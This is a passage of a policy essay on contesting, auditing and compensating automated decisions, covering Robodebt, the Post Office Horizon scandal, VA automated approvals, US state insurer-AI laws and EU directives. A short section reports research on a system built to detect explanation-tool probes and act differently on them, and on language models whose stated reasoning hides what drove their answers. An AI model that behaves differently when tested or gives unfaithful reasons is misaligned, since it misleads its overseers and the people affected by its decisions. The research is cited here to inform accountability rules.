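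Colorado's law applies to more joint decisions, but its exemptions cover some of the settings in which errors do the most harm. Health insurers and hospitals usually need to give patients only a general notice that they use advanced technology. An agency with a system like Michigan's could argue that the fraud-prevention exemption covers false accusations of fraud. The law entitles people to have wrong facts about themselves corrected, but not predictions or scores.

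A reviewer in Colorado must consider the available primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply default to the system's output. California's privacy rules, which also take effect on 1 January, use a similar test, but to determine which decisions are covered. A decision falls outside the rules if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). For covered decisions, businesses must offer either a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a person, with some exceptions.

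Enforcement in Colorado may be light. Individuals cannot sue under the new law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Legislators provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" but complains that it does not bind anyone and gives businesses no real certainty.

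The start date is also somewhat uncertain, because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the original law in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the replacement law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

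### Who loses when the evidence is missing

Even a well-informed person may be unable to prove that a decision is wrong. Whoever has the burden of proof must show that their version is right or lose, so the burden determines who bears the loss when nobody has decisive evidence.

Suppose an agency claims that 1,000 people each owe it 2,000, but 600 of them owe nothing. The payslips that would settle the question survive for half of those who owe the money and half of those who don't. If recipients must disprove the debts, 300 people without payslips will pay a total of 600,000 that they do not owe. If the agency must prove the debts, it will fail to collect 200 real ones, and taxpayers will lose 400,000.

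The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is gathered. A benefits agency can often compel employers to supply payroll records, while a former employee who asks for them may get no reply. If the agency bears the burden, it has a reason to use that power, and fewer cases end without evidence. If recipients bear it, the agency can gain by not requesting the records.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme placed the burden of proof on people who had received welfare benefits. It used simple automated arithmetic rather than AI. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the Tax Office's records showed income for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

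In this simplified example, a benefit pays 500 a fortnight and falls by half of any income above 100 a fortnight. A man claims it for 13 fortnights while he has no work. He then finds a job that pays 2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year. He earned nothing while he was claiming, so he was entitled to all 6,500 that he received.

His annual income is 26,000, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. The scheme treats him as if he had earned that amount in each fortnight on benefits, which would have reduced his benefit by 450, to 50. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of 5,850, although he owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income varies.

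The government had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. The older system found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most serious. From 2016, Robodebt removed most of that human checking and could send up to 20,000 notices a week. A mismatch now became the basis for a debt unless the recipient supplied other evidence.

People had to find old payslips or bank statements, sometimes from further back than the Tax Office tells people to keep records. The notices did not explain how the agency had calculated the debt or when the overpayment had supposedly happened. Someone who did not understand the averaging could not see the mistake in it. Some people had to start repaying while they disputed the debt, so they also bore the interim loss.

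The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Two mothers told a Senate inquiry that their sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Some people did appeal, and from 2017 members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against those rulings, which were not published, and kept using the method on everyone else. It did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. It announced the end of the scheme in May 2020.

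In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement worth about A$1.87 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. The additional compensation was A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Evidence from the commission helped the victims seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

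The scheme also failed to save money. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on it and recovered A$785 million, most of which it later had to repay. The recipients bore the scheme's errors first, but taxpayers ended up paying for the scheme and the compensation.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, a similar burden helped convict innocent people. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999, was accounting software with no AI. Its faults made money appear to be missing from local branches. The Post Office interpreted its contracts with the subpostmasters who ran the branches as requiring them to cover shortfalls, and many used their savings to do so. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of these cases.

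Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was impractical. Courts then fell back on presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could challenge this presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults.

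Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 over £74,000 that the Horizon computer system showed as missing. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults. Such convictions resulted partly from the presumption that computers work properly and partly from the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence that would have helped the defence. The presumption made this failure more damaging, because silence about the faults counted in the prosecution's favour.

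In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more through legislation in 2024. By then many of the subpostmasters had lost their businesses or homes, and some had died.

The presumption was still law at the end of 2025, after the convictions had been overturned, although the Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence on reform early that year. Reform is difficult partly because courts use computer evidence constantly, and prosecutors could not call an expert to vouch for every text message or breath test. Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The party relying on the computer would first disclose its known faults, error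 logs and security records. If those raised doubts about the computer's reliability, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence.

This approach would suit AI systems well because a vendor can seldom prove that a system never makes mistakes, but can disclose its error rate, recent updates and complaints about similar cases. An affected person would then have this information before having to prove anything.

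### Misleading explanations, gaming and trade secrets

A clear explanation can still be false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a system that classified defendants by race and disguised it so that two popular explanation tools often attributed its decisions to irrelevant features. The tools test a system on many slightly altered cases, and the disguised system detected these artificial cases and treated them differently from real ones.

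Language models can give misleading reasons without anyone intending it. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. Human caseworkers may also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. A plausible false reason can be worse than none if it persuades a claimant not to appeal.

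An agency can test some of the explanations it gives for its decisions. If a claimant is told they were refused because a specialist's report was missing, staff can add a suitable report to the file and see whether the system's output changes. In a joint decision, they also need to know whether the caseworker would then decide differently. A claimant mainly needs to know what evidence would change the result, and these tests can help show that without fully explaining how the system works.

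Whether disclosure helps people game a decision depends on what the agency discloses. If it tells a claimant that a medical report is missing and the claimant supplies a genuine one, the decision becomes more accurate. But a fraudster who learns that the agency checks only claims above 5,000 can ask for 4,999. The agency therefore has a good reason to keep that limit secret while it is choosing whom to investigate. That reason is much weaker once the agency accuses a particular person, who cannot answer the accusation without seeing the evidence.

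In 2020 a Dutch court ruled on SyRI, a government system that searched combined personal data for signs of benefit fraud. The government had refused to reveal the risk model, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the system too opaque to justify its intrusion into private life.

The trade-secret objection is weaker in individual cases, because a person can usually contest a decision without the source code. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Colorado's law lets the organisation withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so, but gives a refused applicant no right to have a judge examine what was withheld.

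An organisation may sometimes have to choose between keeping a system secret and using it. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's secret algorithm to decide which teachers to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge accepted that the company could protect its trade secrets, but allowed the teachers' claim to proceed because they had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The judge explained that if the teachers won, the remedy would be to stop the district from basing dismissals on scores from a secret algorithm, and the company could still keep the algorithm secret. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that could not be verified.

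## Review that does not depend on a complaint

Clear reasons and a fair burden of proof mainly help people who contest a decision. To protect everyone else, an organisation can stop its software from refusing people, or hold an automatic review, which is a second examination that the affected person doesn't have to request. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What triggers a human check | Who pays | How it can fail |
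|---|---|---|---|
| Software may approve but not refuse | A claim fails a rule for automatic approval | The deploying organisation, for staff and for wrong approvals | Staff confirm refusals too readily, or a backlog builds up |
| Upheld refusals go to an outside reviewer | The organisation rejects an appeal | In Medicare, taxpayers fund the reviewer and the insurer pays for care it wrongly refused | Nobody makes the first appeal |
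| Auditors examine refusals at random | Chance | The organisation or a public inspector | The audit measures errors but corrects only those in the sample |
| The organisation corrects every similar case | Someone finds a fault that affected many people | The organisation, or the taxpayer behind it | Nobody looks for the other cases, or a time limit cuts the arrears |

### Software that can approve but not refuse

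If software can only approve claims and people decide the rest, most of the software's mistakes will favour the claimant. The US Department of Veterans Affairs began using such a system in 2020 for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly benefit for the families of people who died from an injury or illness connected to military service. The software extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules that staff wrote. If a claim meets every rule, the software approves it, authorises the payment and writes the letter, with no human involvement. If the claim fails any rule, it goes to staff, who gather evidence and decide it as usual.

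The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) covers about 8,100 automated approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. Reviewers checked a random sample of 160 and estimated that at least 8,000 of the approvals had a legal or procedural defect, and that at least 2% led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. The payment figures are cautious lower limits because the sample contained only nine payment errors. The best estimates were about 5% and $6.7 million.

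Some press reports made the results sound much worse than they were. The headline of WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* suggests that almost every family received the wrong decision, but the inspector general found that the evidence supported most of the approvals. The typical defect was in the paperwork. For example, letters listed "The application" as evidence without giving its form number or the date it arrived, and internal summaries listed disabilities in the wrong order. WFDD also describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, although that figure includes underpayments.

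Some of the paperwork defects could still harm families. At least 7,000 letters left out findings in the family's favour, such as that the death was connected to military service. These findings normally bind officials who review the claim later, so a widow without a written record of them is in a weaker position if the department tries to stop her payments.

The software sometimes failed to pay an extra allowance to surviving spouses who needed a caregiver, and it also approved some claims without the necessary medical evidence. A lawyer told WFDD about a veteran who had high blood pressure connected to military service but whose death certificate listed a different condition, pulmonary hypertension, as the cause of death. The software treated the two conditions as the same.

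The inspector general examined only approvals, so the results don't show how many valid claims failed the software's rules, how long those families waited or how often staff then wrongly refused their claims. WFDD mentions a related federal review that found underpayment rates as high as 16% for certain burial and transport benefits, because automated systems had rejected claims prematurely. A system protects claimants in this way only if it cannot refuse a claim.

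Congress has instead favoured having staff approve claims. The 2022 PACT Act asked the department to explain how it would follow this and other principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The department's lawyers regard these principles as aspirations, and the department did not tell Congress in its plan that software was approving some claims alone. Requiring a person to check every approval might have caught some overpayments and poor letters, but it would have delayed payments to bereaved families. If 5% of approvals contain a payment error, the earlier formula implies that a checker would reduce errors only if they were more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one.

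Claimants whose cases go to staff can still lose out if the agency uses automation to cut jobs. Suppose an agency receives 6,000 simple claims a year, which take staff one hour each, and 4,000 complicated ones, which take three hours each, for a total of 18,000 hours of work. If software approves all the simple claims, staff have only 40% of the claims left, but these still take 12,000 hours. If the agency cut its staff to 40% of their original number, they would have only 7,200 hours, enough for 2,400 claims. The other 1,600 claimants would join the backlog each year, probably including many with old paper records or unusual family circumstances.

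### State laws that reserve medical refusals for clinicians

Many American states have adopted a similar rule for health insurers: AI can help approve treatment, but a clinician must approve any refusal. California's law, described in Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*, took effect in January 2025. By August 2025, Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) counted six states with such laws. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota have since banned refusals based solely on AI. In 2026, state legislators introduced 45 bills on insurers' use of AI, and six had become law by the time Manatt Health published its summary.

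The laws differ in how much influence they allow AI. Texas bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association, but allows it to provide administrative support and detect fraud. Nebraska prohibits only the use of AI output as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). If the law did not cover delay, an insurer could comply while leaving a request unanswered. From January 2027, Utah will require clinicians to make a judgement independent of the AI's recommendation, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

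Colorado's law, *House Bill 26-1139*, also applies from January 2027. It expressly allows AI to speed up approvals. When an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, a clinician competent in the relevant area must review and approve the refusal. The AI must use the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups, and keep audit logs. A regulator might use those logs to check how often clinicians depart from the AI's recommendation.

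Insurers pay for the extra clinicians and probably pass some of the cost on through premiums. Under these laws, a clinician can still approve a refusal after a brief glance, and earlier evidence showed that reviewers often miss errors. Even the strict Texas rule may not help if software assembles the medical file as "administrative support" and leaves out the decisive letter.

State laws also do not reach everyone. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides much state law and gives patients only limited remedies (Monahan, 2026, *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*). States generally cannot apply their insurance rules to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance. These plans cover about two thirds of American workers with health coverage from their employer.

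### Sending upheld refusals to an outside reviewer

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing more. Medicaid insurers and those selling individual plans on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, don't have to do this. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares how the largest insurers in each programme handled non-urgent requests in 2025.

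| Programme | Requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned | Range of overturn rates among insurers | Automatic outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 40% to over 90% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 22% to 81% | No |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% | 16% to 54% | No |

The health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review may explain part of the difference. Insurers have a reason to examine appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will see every refusal they uphold. Centene's results fit this explanation. The insurer overturned more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage but only 54% in the marketplace.

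However, the programmes differ in their patients, treatments and coverage rules. Medicare patients are mostly older, and their doctors may appeal different kinds of refusal or be more likely to supply missing documents. UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid without automatic review, so other factors can produce a high rate. A high rate may also reflect careless first decisions rather than careful appeals. A state could get better evidence by introducing automatic review in some regions before others and comparing how insurers' decisions change.

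The protection also begins only after someone has appealed once. Of the 4.1 million refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2024, insurers upheld only about 90,000 on appeal, so automatic review directly covered about 2% of refusals. The other patients benefit only if the prospect of review makes insurers more careful from the start.

Suppose an insurer upholds 700 refusals on appeal, 200 of them wrongly. If 10% of patients, whether rightly or wrongly refused, pursue the case further and the outside reviewer corrects 80% of the errors it sees, 16 patients get their treatment. If all 700 cases go to the reviewer automatically, 160 patients get it. At 300 per review, the extra 630 reviews cost 189,000, or about 1,300 for each additional error corrected. That could be good value for an expensive or urgent treatment but not for a minor one.

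An incomplete file can mislead even an independent reviewer, so asking the patient's doctor whether anything is missing would be an easy precaution.

### Auditing refusals at random

A random audit can show how often an organisation's refusals are wrong, because every refusal has a known chance of selection, whether or not the person complained. An overturn rate cannot show this because it covers only the decisions that people challenged.

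Suppose an agency refuses 50,000 claims a year. Auditors choose 400 at random, re-examine them thoroughly and find that 80, or 20%, were wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.039

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 16% and 24%, or 8,000 to 12,000 wrongful refusals. The margin depends mainly on how many cases the auditors examine, so a sample of 400 would be almost as informative for an agency with 5 million refusals. Halving the margin would take 1,600 cases. If each case takes a day, auditing 400 needs about two full-time staff.

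A simple random sample may contain too few people from a group that rarely appeals, even though the agency knows least about its errors in that group. Auditors can therefore sample that group more heavily.

| | People who often appeal | People who seldom appeal | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 17.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Margin if auditors examine 320 and 80 cases | 4.2 points | 10.0 points | 3.9 points |
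| Margin if auditors examine 200 from each group | 5.3 points | 6.4 points | 4.4 points |

With equal samples, the auditors learn much more about the second group and lose little precision overall. They would find errors in 95 of the 400 cases, or almost 24%, but this overstates the overall rate because the second group is overrepresented in the sample. Each sampled case from the first group represents 200 refusals, and each from the second represents 50. Weighting the cases accordingly gives the correct overall rate of 20%.

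The VA Office of Inspector General used this method in its review of survivors' benefits. Early tests had suggested a higher risk of error when the cause of death was high blood pressure, so the reviewers drew half of their sample from these cases, which made up only 12% of approvals. They then weighted the results. The department objected that the review had not shown these cases to be more prone to error, although the reviewers had never said they were.

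Some American programmes already audit random samples of refusals. Since the early 2000s, the Department of Labor has required states to audit samples of refused unemployment claims as well as paid ones. States also check samples of refusals and terminations in food assistance, but the federal penalties in that programme depend on errors in the payments people receive, so a state can wrongly refuse families without increasing its penalty. An audit has more effect if the organisation loses money or has to change its system when the error rate is too high.

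An audit can also miss errors that its method does not cover. The veterans' department regularly reviewed its automated approvals, but its checklist focused on whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. The checklist did not cover all the information the law requires in letters, so reviewers could pass thousands of decisions with the same defect. Auditors of refusals may also need to contact some claimants to find evidence missing from the file.

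### Correcting everyone affected by the same fault

In the example above, the auditors can correct the 80 errors they find, but about 9,900 other people remain wrongly refused. If many of the errors share a cause, the agency can look for everyone that cause affected.

Michigan's unemployment agency faced a federal lawsuit and widespread criticism after its automated system falsely accused people of fraud. It then re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, including findings that nobody had appealed.

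| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The system with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings and said in 2017 that it was refunding about $21 million. The lower error rate in the second group may mean that staff caught some mistakes, or that they handled different kinds of case. Either way, staff failed to catch thousands of false accusations. The repayments came years after the agency had taken people's wages and tax refunds, so the review did not spare them the loss in the meantime.

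A British example shows how a time limit can weaken such a correction. From 2011, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved people from older incapacity benefits to a new one, Employment and Support Allowance, but often failed to check whether they qualified for an extra payment based on low income. It later reviewed about 600,000 cases, and by June 2021 it had paid £613 million to 118,000 people, an average of about £5,200 each. DWP originally planned to pay arrears only from October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the mistake. People underpaid before then would have lost part of their arrears because the error had gone unnoticed for so long. DWP dropped the limit in 2018 after the charity Child Poverty Action Group took legal action.

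Many organisations fix a fault without correcting the past decisions it affected. In April 2020, an analyst at the US veterans' department reported that automated decisions on survivors' benefits listed only the death certificate as evidence. The department closed the report that month without changing the system, and the VA Office of Inspector General found the same defect years later. The Inspector General's three recommendations cover future decisions, quality checks and what the department told Congress, but not a search for survivors the department had underpaid. The department planned to add improvements to a new system by the end of October 2026, but these would not by themselves help someone who had already missed out on the caregiver allowance.

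To find similar cases, an organisation needs records of which version of the system handled each claim and the evidence the system used. If the system follows fixed rules, staff can search for every claim that a faulty rule affected. A machine-learning system may have no single rule to search for, but staff can run the corrected system on old refusals and re-examine those where the result changes.

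Suppose an agency discovers that its AI overlooked scanned letters in a group of 10,000 refusals, and that 2,000 of those refusals were wrong. If appeals correct 13% of the errors, as in the earlier example, 1,740 people remain without the benefit. Checking all 10,000 files at 100 each would cost 1 million and could find every error. If the corrected AI instead selects 3,000 files that contain 1,800 of the errors, checking them would cost 300,000 but miss 200 people. The agency could audit a sample of the other 7,000 files to estimate how many errors remain, and write to everyone in the group to invite them to ask for a review.

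A search may also find that some people were overpaid. If the agency reclaims the money, it can cause hardship to people who spent it in good faith and may make claimants afraid of any review. The lawyer quoted by WFDD said the veterans' department usually does not create a debt when its own administrative mistake caused an overpayment. The department may still propose to end the payments, and the survivor then has only a limited time to ask for a hearing.

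### The EU's rules for platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), combines some of these protections for people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It covers decisions that automated systems make or support, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve the system's output.

At least every two years, whether or not anyone has complained, platforms must evaluate how such decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff who carry it out and oversee the systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish those staff for doing their job, which reduces their personal risk in disagreeing with a system.

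Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

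The directive does not expressly require the platform to reopen past decisions about other workers. If one driver proves that the software mistook a shared home address for fraud, the platform must prevent a repeat of the mistake, but drivers already suspended because of it may still have to complain. The rights to reasons, review and correction exclude some self-employed people who offer services to consumers through a platform. A separate EU regulation covers them.

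A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas suggests how much such reviews might matter. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and may not represent Europe, but it describes people who lost access to work before anyone established that they had done anything wrong.

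Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had completed consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met some of the requirements, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on platform workers' employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft law, including Germany and Denmark. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that unions fear some countries will use the process to weaken existing labour law, although the directive says that implementing it is not a valid reason for reducing protection.

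The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country puts it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Some can already challenge automated decisions under data-protection law, and in August Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but the fines do not go to workers who lost income in the meantime.

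## Liability and compensation

The Dutch fine on Uber goes to the state, not to the drivers who lost their work. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, sends money to the injured person instead. It aims to repair the loss and to give whoever caused it a reason to prevent the next one. A payment can achieve the first aim without the second. The disabled woman in the earlier example needs 524 to cover her interest and late fees. If the agency pays her but compensates only one in ten of the people it wrongly refuses, it repairs her loss and still has little reason to avoid the next error.

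### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, because that party can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. He also took into account the hardship of leaving a large loss with one person and the expense of deciding who pays.

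Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, and 200 of the refusals are wrong because its software skips scanned letters. Each wrongful refusal does harm worth 4,000, so the total is 800,000 a year.

| Party | Possible precaution | Yearly cost | Errors prevented | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Make the software read scanned letters | 60,000 | 180 | 333 |
| Deploying organisation | Have staff open the full record before every refusal | 250,000 | 160 | 1,563 |
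| Reviewer | Spend longer on the file the software assembled | 100,000 | 0 | No error prevented |
| Affected person | Send every document again | 400,000 | 100 | 4,000 |

On these figures, the vendor should bear the cost. Once the vendor fixes the software, the remaining 20 errors cause 80,000 in harm, so it is no longer worth spending 250,000 to have staff open every record. Making the reviewer pay would not prevent any errors, because the letter is not in the file.

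Other errors are easiest for other parties to prevent. The agency sets the threshold and the caseload, a reviewer can read a refusal before signing it, and a claimant can most easily supply the right bank details.

If the law lets the claimant recover from the agency, she need not work out which party was at fault. Unlike her, the agency can bargain with the vendor over the software's quality and who pays for its faults. But software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes, often at about a year's fees, so the agency may have to bear losses that only the vendor could have prevented cheaply.

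### What an injured person must prove

| Regime | What the injured person must prove | Who bears harm that reasonable care would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The injured person |
| Strict liability for products | A defect in the product caused the harm | The manufacturer, if a defect caused it |
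| No-fault fund | The harm is of a kind the fund covers | Everyone who pays into the fund |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors a year, each causing 4,000 in harm, and reasonable care would prevent 700 of them at a cost of 1 million. An organisation has good reason to take that care whether it is liable for negligence or strictly liable for every error, since it avoids far more in damages than it spends. The other 300 errors still cause 1.2 million in harm, which claimants bear under negligence and the organisation bears under strict liability.

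Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a careful organisation liable only for negligence can use a harmful system more and more without paying for the extra harm. Under strict liability it pays for every error, so it also has a reason to consider whether to use the system at all.

New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for accidents since 1974. It covers many injuries from medical treatment, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. A patient must still link the injury to the treatment, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. Such a fund is weak at deterring errors, because a hospital that makes many may contribute no more than one that makes few. A fund for AI errors could charge each organisation according to its audited error rate. It would also need to check claims, since the Dutch childcare scheme appears to have compensated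 thousands of people who were not victims.

### When two failures lead to one error

Causation is hard to prove in a joint decision because each party can say the other would or should have prevented the error. The vendor argues that its tool only gave advice and that a competent caseworker would have rejected it, while the agency argues that a sound tool would have given the caseworker the right file. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's failure. If either party could have prevented the harm by doing its job, both failures meet that test.

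The test fails when each error alone was enough to cause the harm. Suppose the software left out the specialist's letter and the caseworker signed the refusal without opening the file. Including the letter would not have changed the decision, because nobody read the file, and neither would reading the file, because the letter was not in it. Both parties can plausibly argue that their error made no difference, so a strict application of the test would leave the claimant without compensation. Courts make exceptions for harm with several sufficient causes, but she would still need evidence from inside two organisations.

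Victims of careless review can also go uncompensated because they cannot prove that it caused their loss. Suppose careful reviewers would catch 40% of a tool's wrongful refusals, but an agency's reviewers do not look and catch none. Their carelessness harms 40 of every 100 wrongly refused claimants, but no claimant can show that she was probably one of the 40, so all 100 lose under the ordinary civil standard of proof. If a court instead awarded each of them 40% of her 4,000 loss, the agency would pay 160,000 in total, equal to the harm its carelessness caused. Some American courts allow patients to claim for a lost chance in this way, but Britain's highest court rejected such a claim in a 2005 cancer case, *Gregg v Scott*.

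Courts also have to decide how much each party pays. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole sum from either defendant, who must then pursue the other for its share. If each defendant pays only its own share, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the injured person loses the share of anyone who is insolvent or immune.

### Penalties when most errors go undetected

As the earlier threshold example showed, an organisation that pays only for the errors someone corrects bears only part of the harm it does. Let H be the harm from a wrongful refusal, c the probability that someone corrects it, and S the sum the organisation then pays. Its expected payment for each wrongful refusal is c × S. For this to equal H:

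S = H / c

The Medicare Advantage figures can illustrate the size of the penalty. If 11.5% of wrongful denials are appealed and 80.7% of those appeals succeed, c is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 0.093, and the multiplier is about 10.8. An insurer would have to pay about 43,100 for each corrected denial that caused 4,000 in harm.

This is only an illustration, because the two percentages describe all refusals, not just wrongful ones. If patients appealed 20% of wrongful refusals and won 95% of those appeals, the multiplier would be 5.3.

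Merely withholding the fee when a refusal is reversed, as Medicare does in the WISeR pilot, does little to deter wrongful refusals. With the earlier fee of $900 and the same illustrative probability of correction, a vendor can expect about $816 from each wrongful refusal, compared with $900 without withholding. To remove the expected profit, Medicare would have to charge the vendor about $8,800 for each reversal, and even that would not account for the harm to the patient.

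Some American laws do not fully compensate people for harm. A patient in an employer's health plan who wins a claim under ERISA can generally recover the refused benefit and sometimes legal fees, so the insurer mostly pays what it already owed. The patient generally cannot recover damages for the harm of going without treatment.

Large multipliers have two drawbacks. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. A multiplier of 10.8 means punitive damages of 9.8 times the compensation, which is at the edge of that limit. A large penalty could also push an insurer to approve invalid requests, especially if it applied when a doctor won an appeal by supplying a document the insurer had never seen. Random audits are a better solution where practical. If they raised the probability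 of correction to 50%, the multiplier would fall to 2.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes some claims against vendors easier to prove. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Systems supplied earlier stay under the old rules unless someone later modifies them substantially.

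The directive treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, and a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that it introduces in an update or fails to fix with one.

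The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules help her when evidence is missing. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

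A further presumption could help with opaque AI systems. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

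The provision on third parties may be the most useful one for joint decisions. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that someone else's mistake also contributed. Suppose defective software misses a brain bleed, and a radiologist carelessly agrees with it. The vendor must compensate the patient in full and can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital, so the patient does not have to wait for them to settle who pays what.

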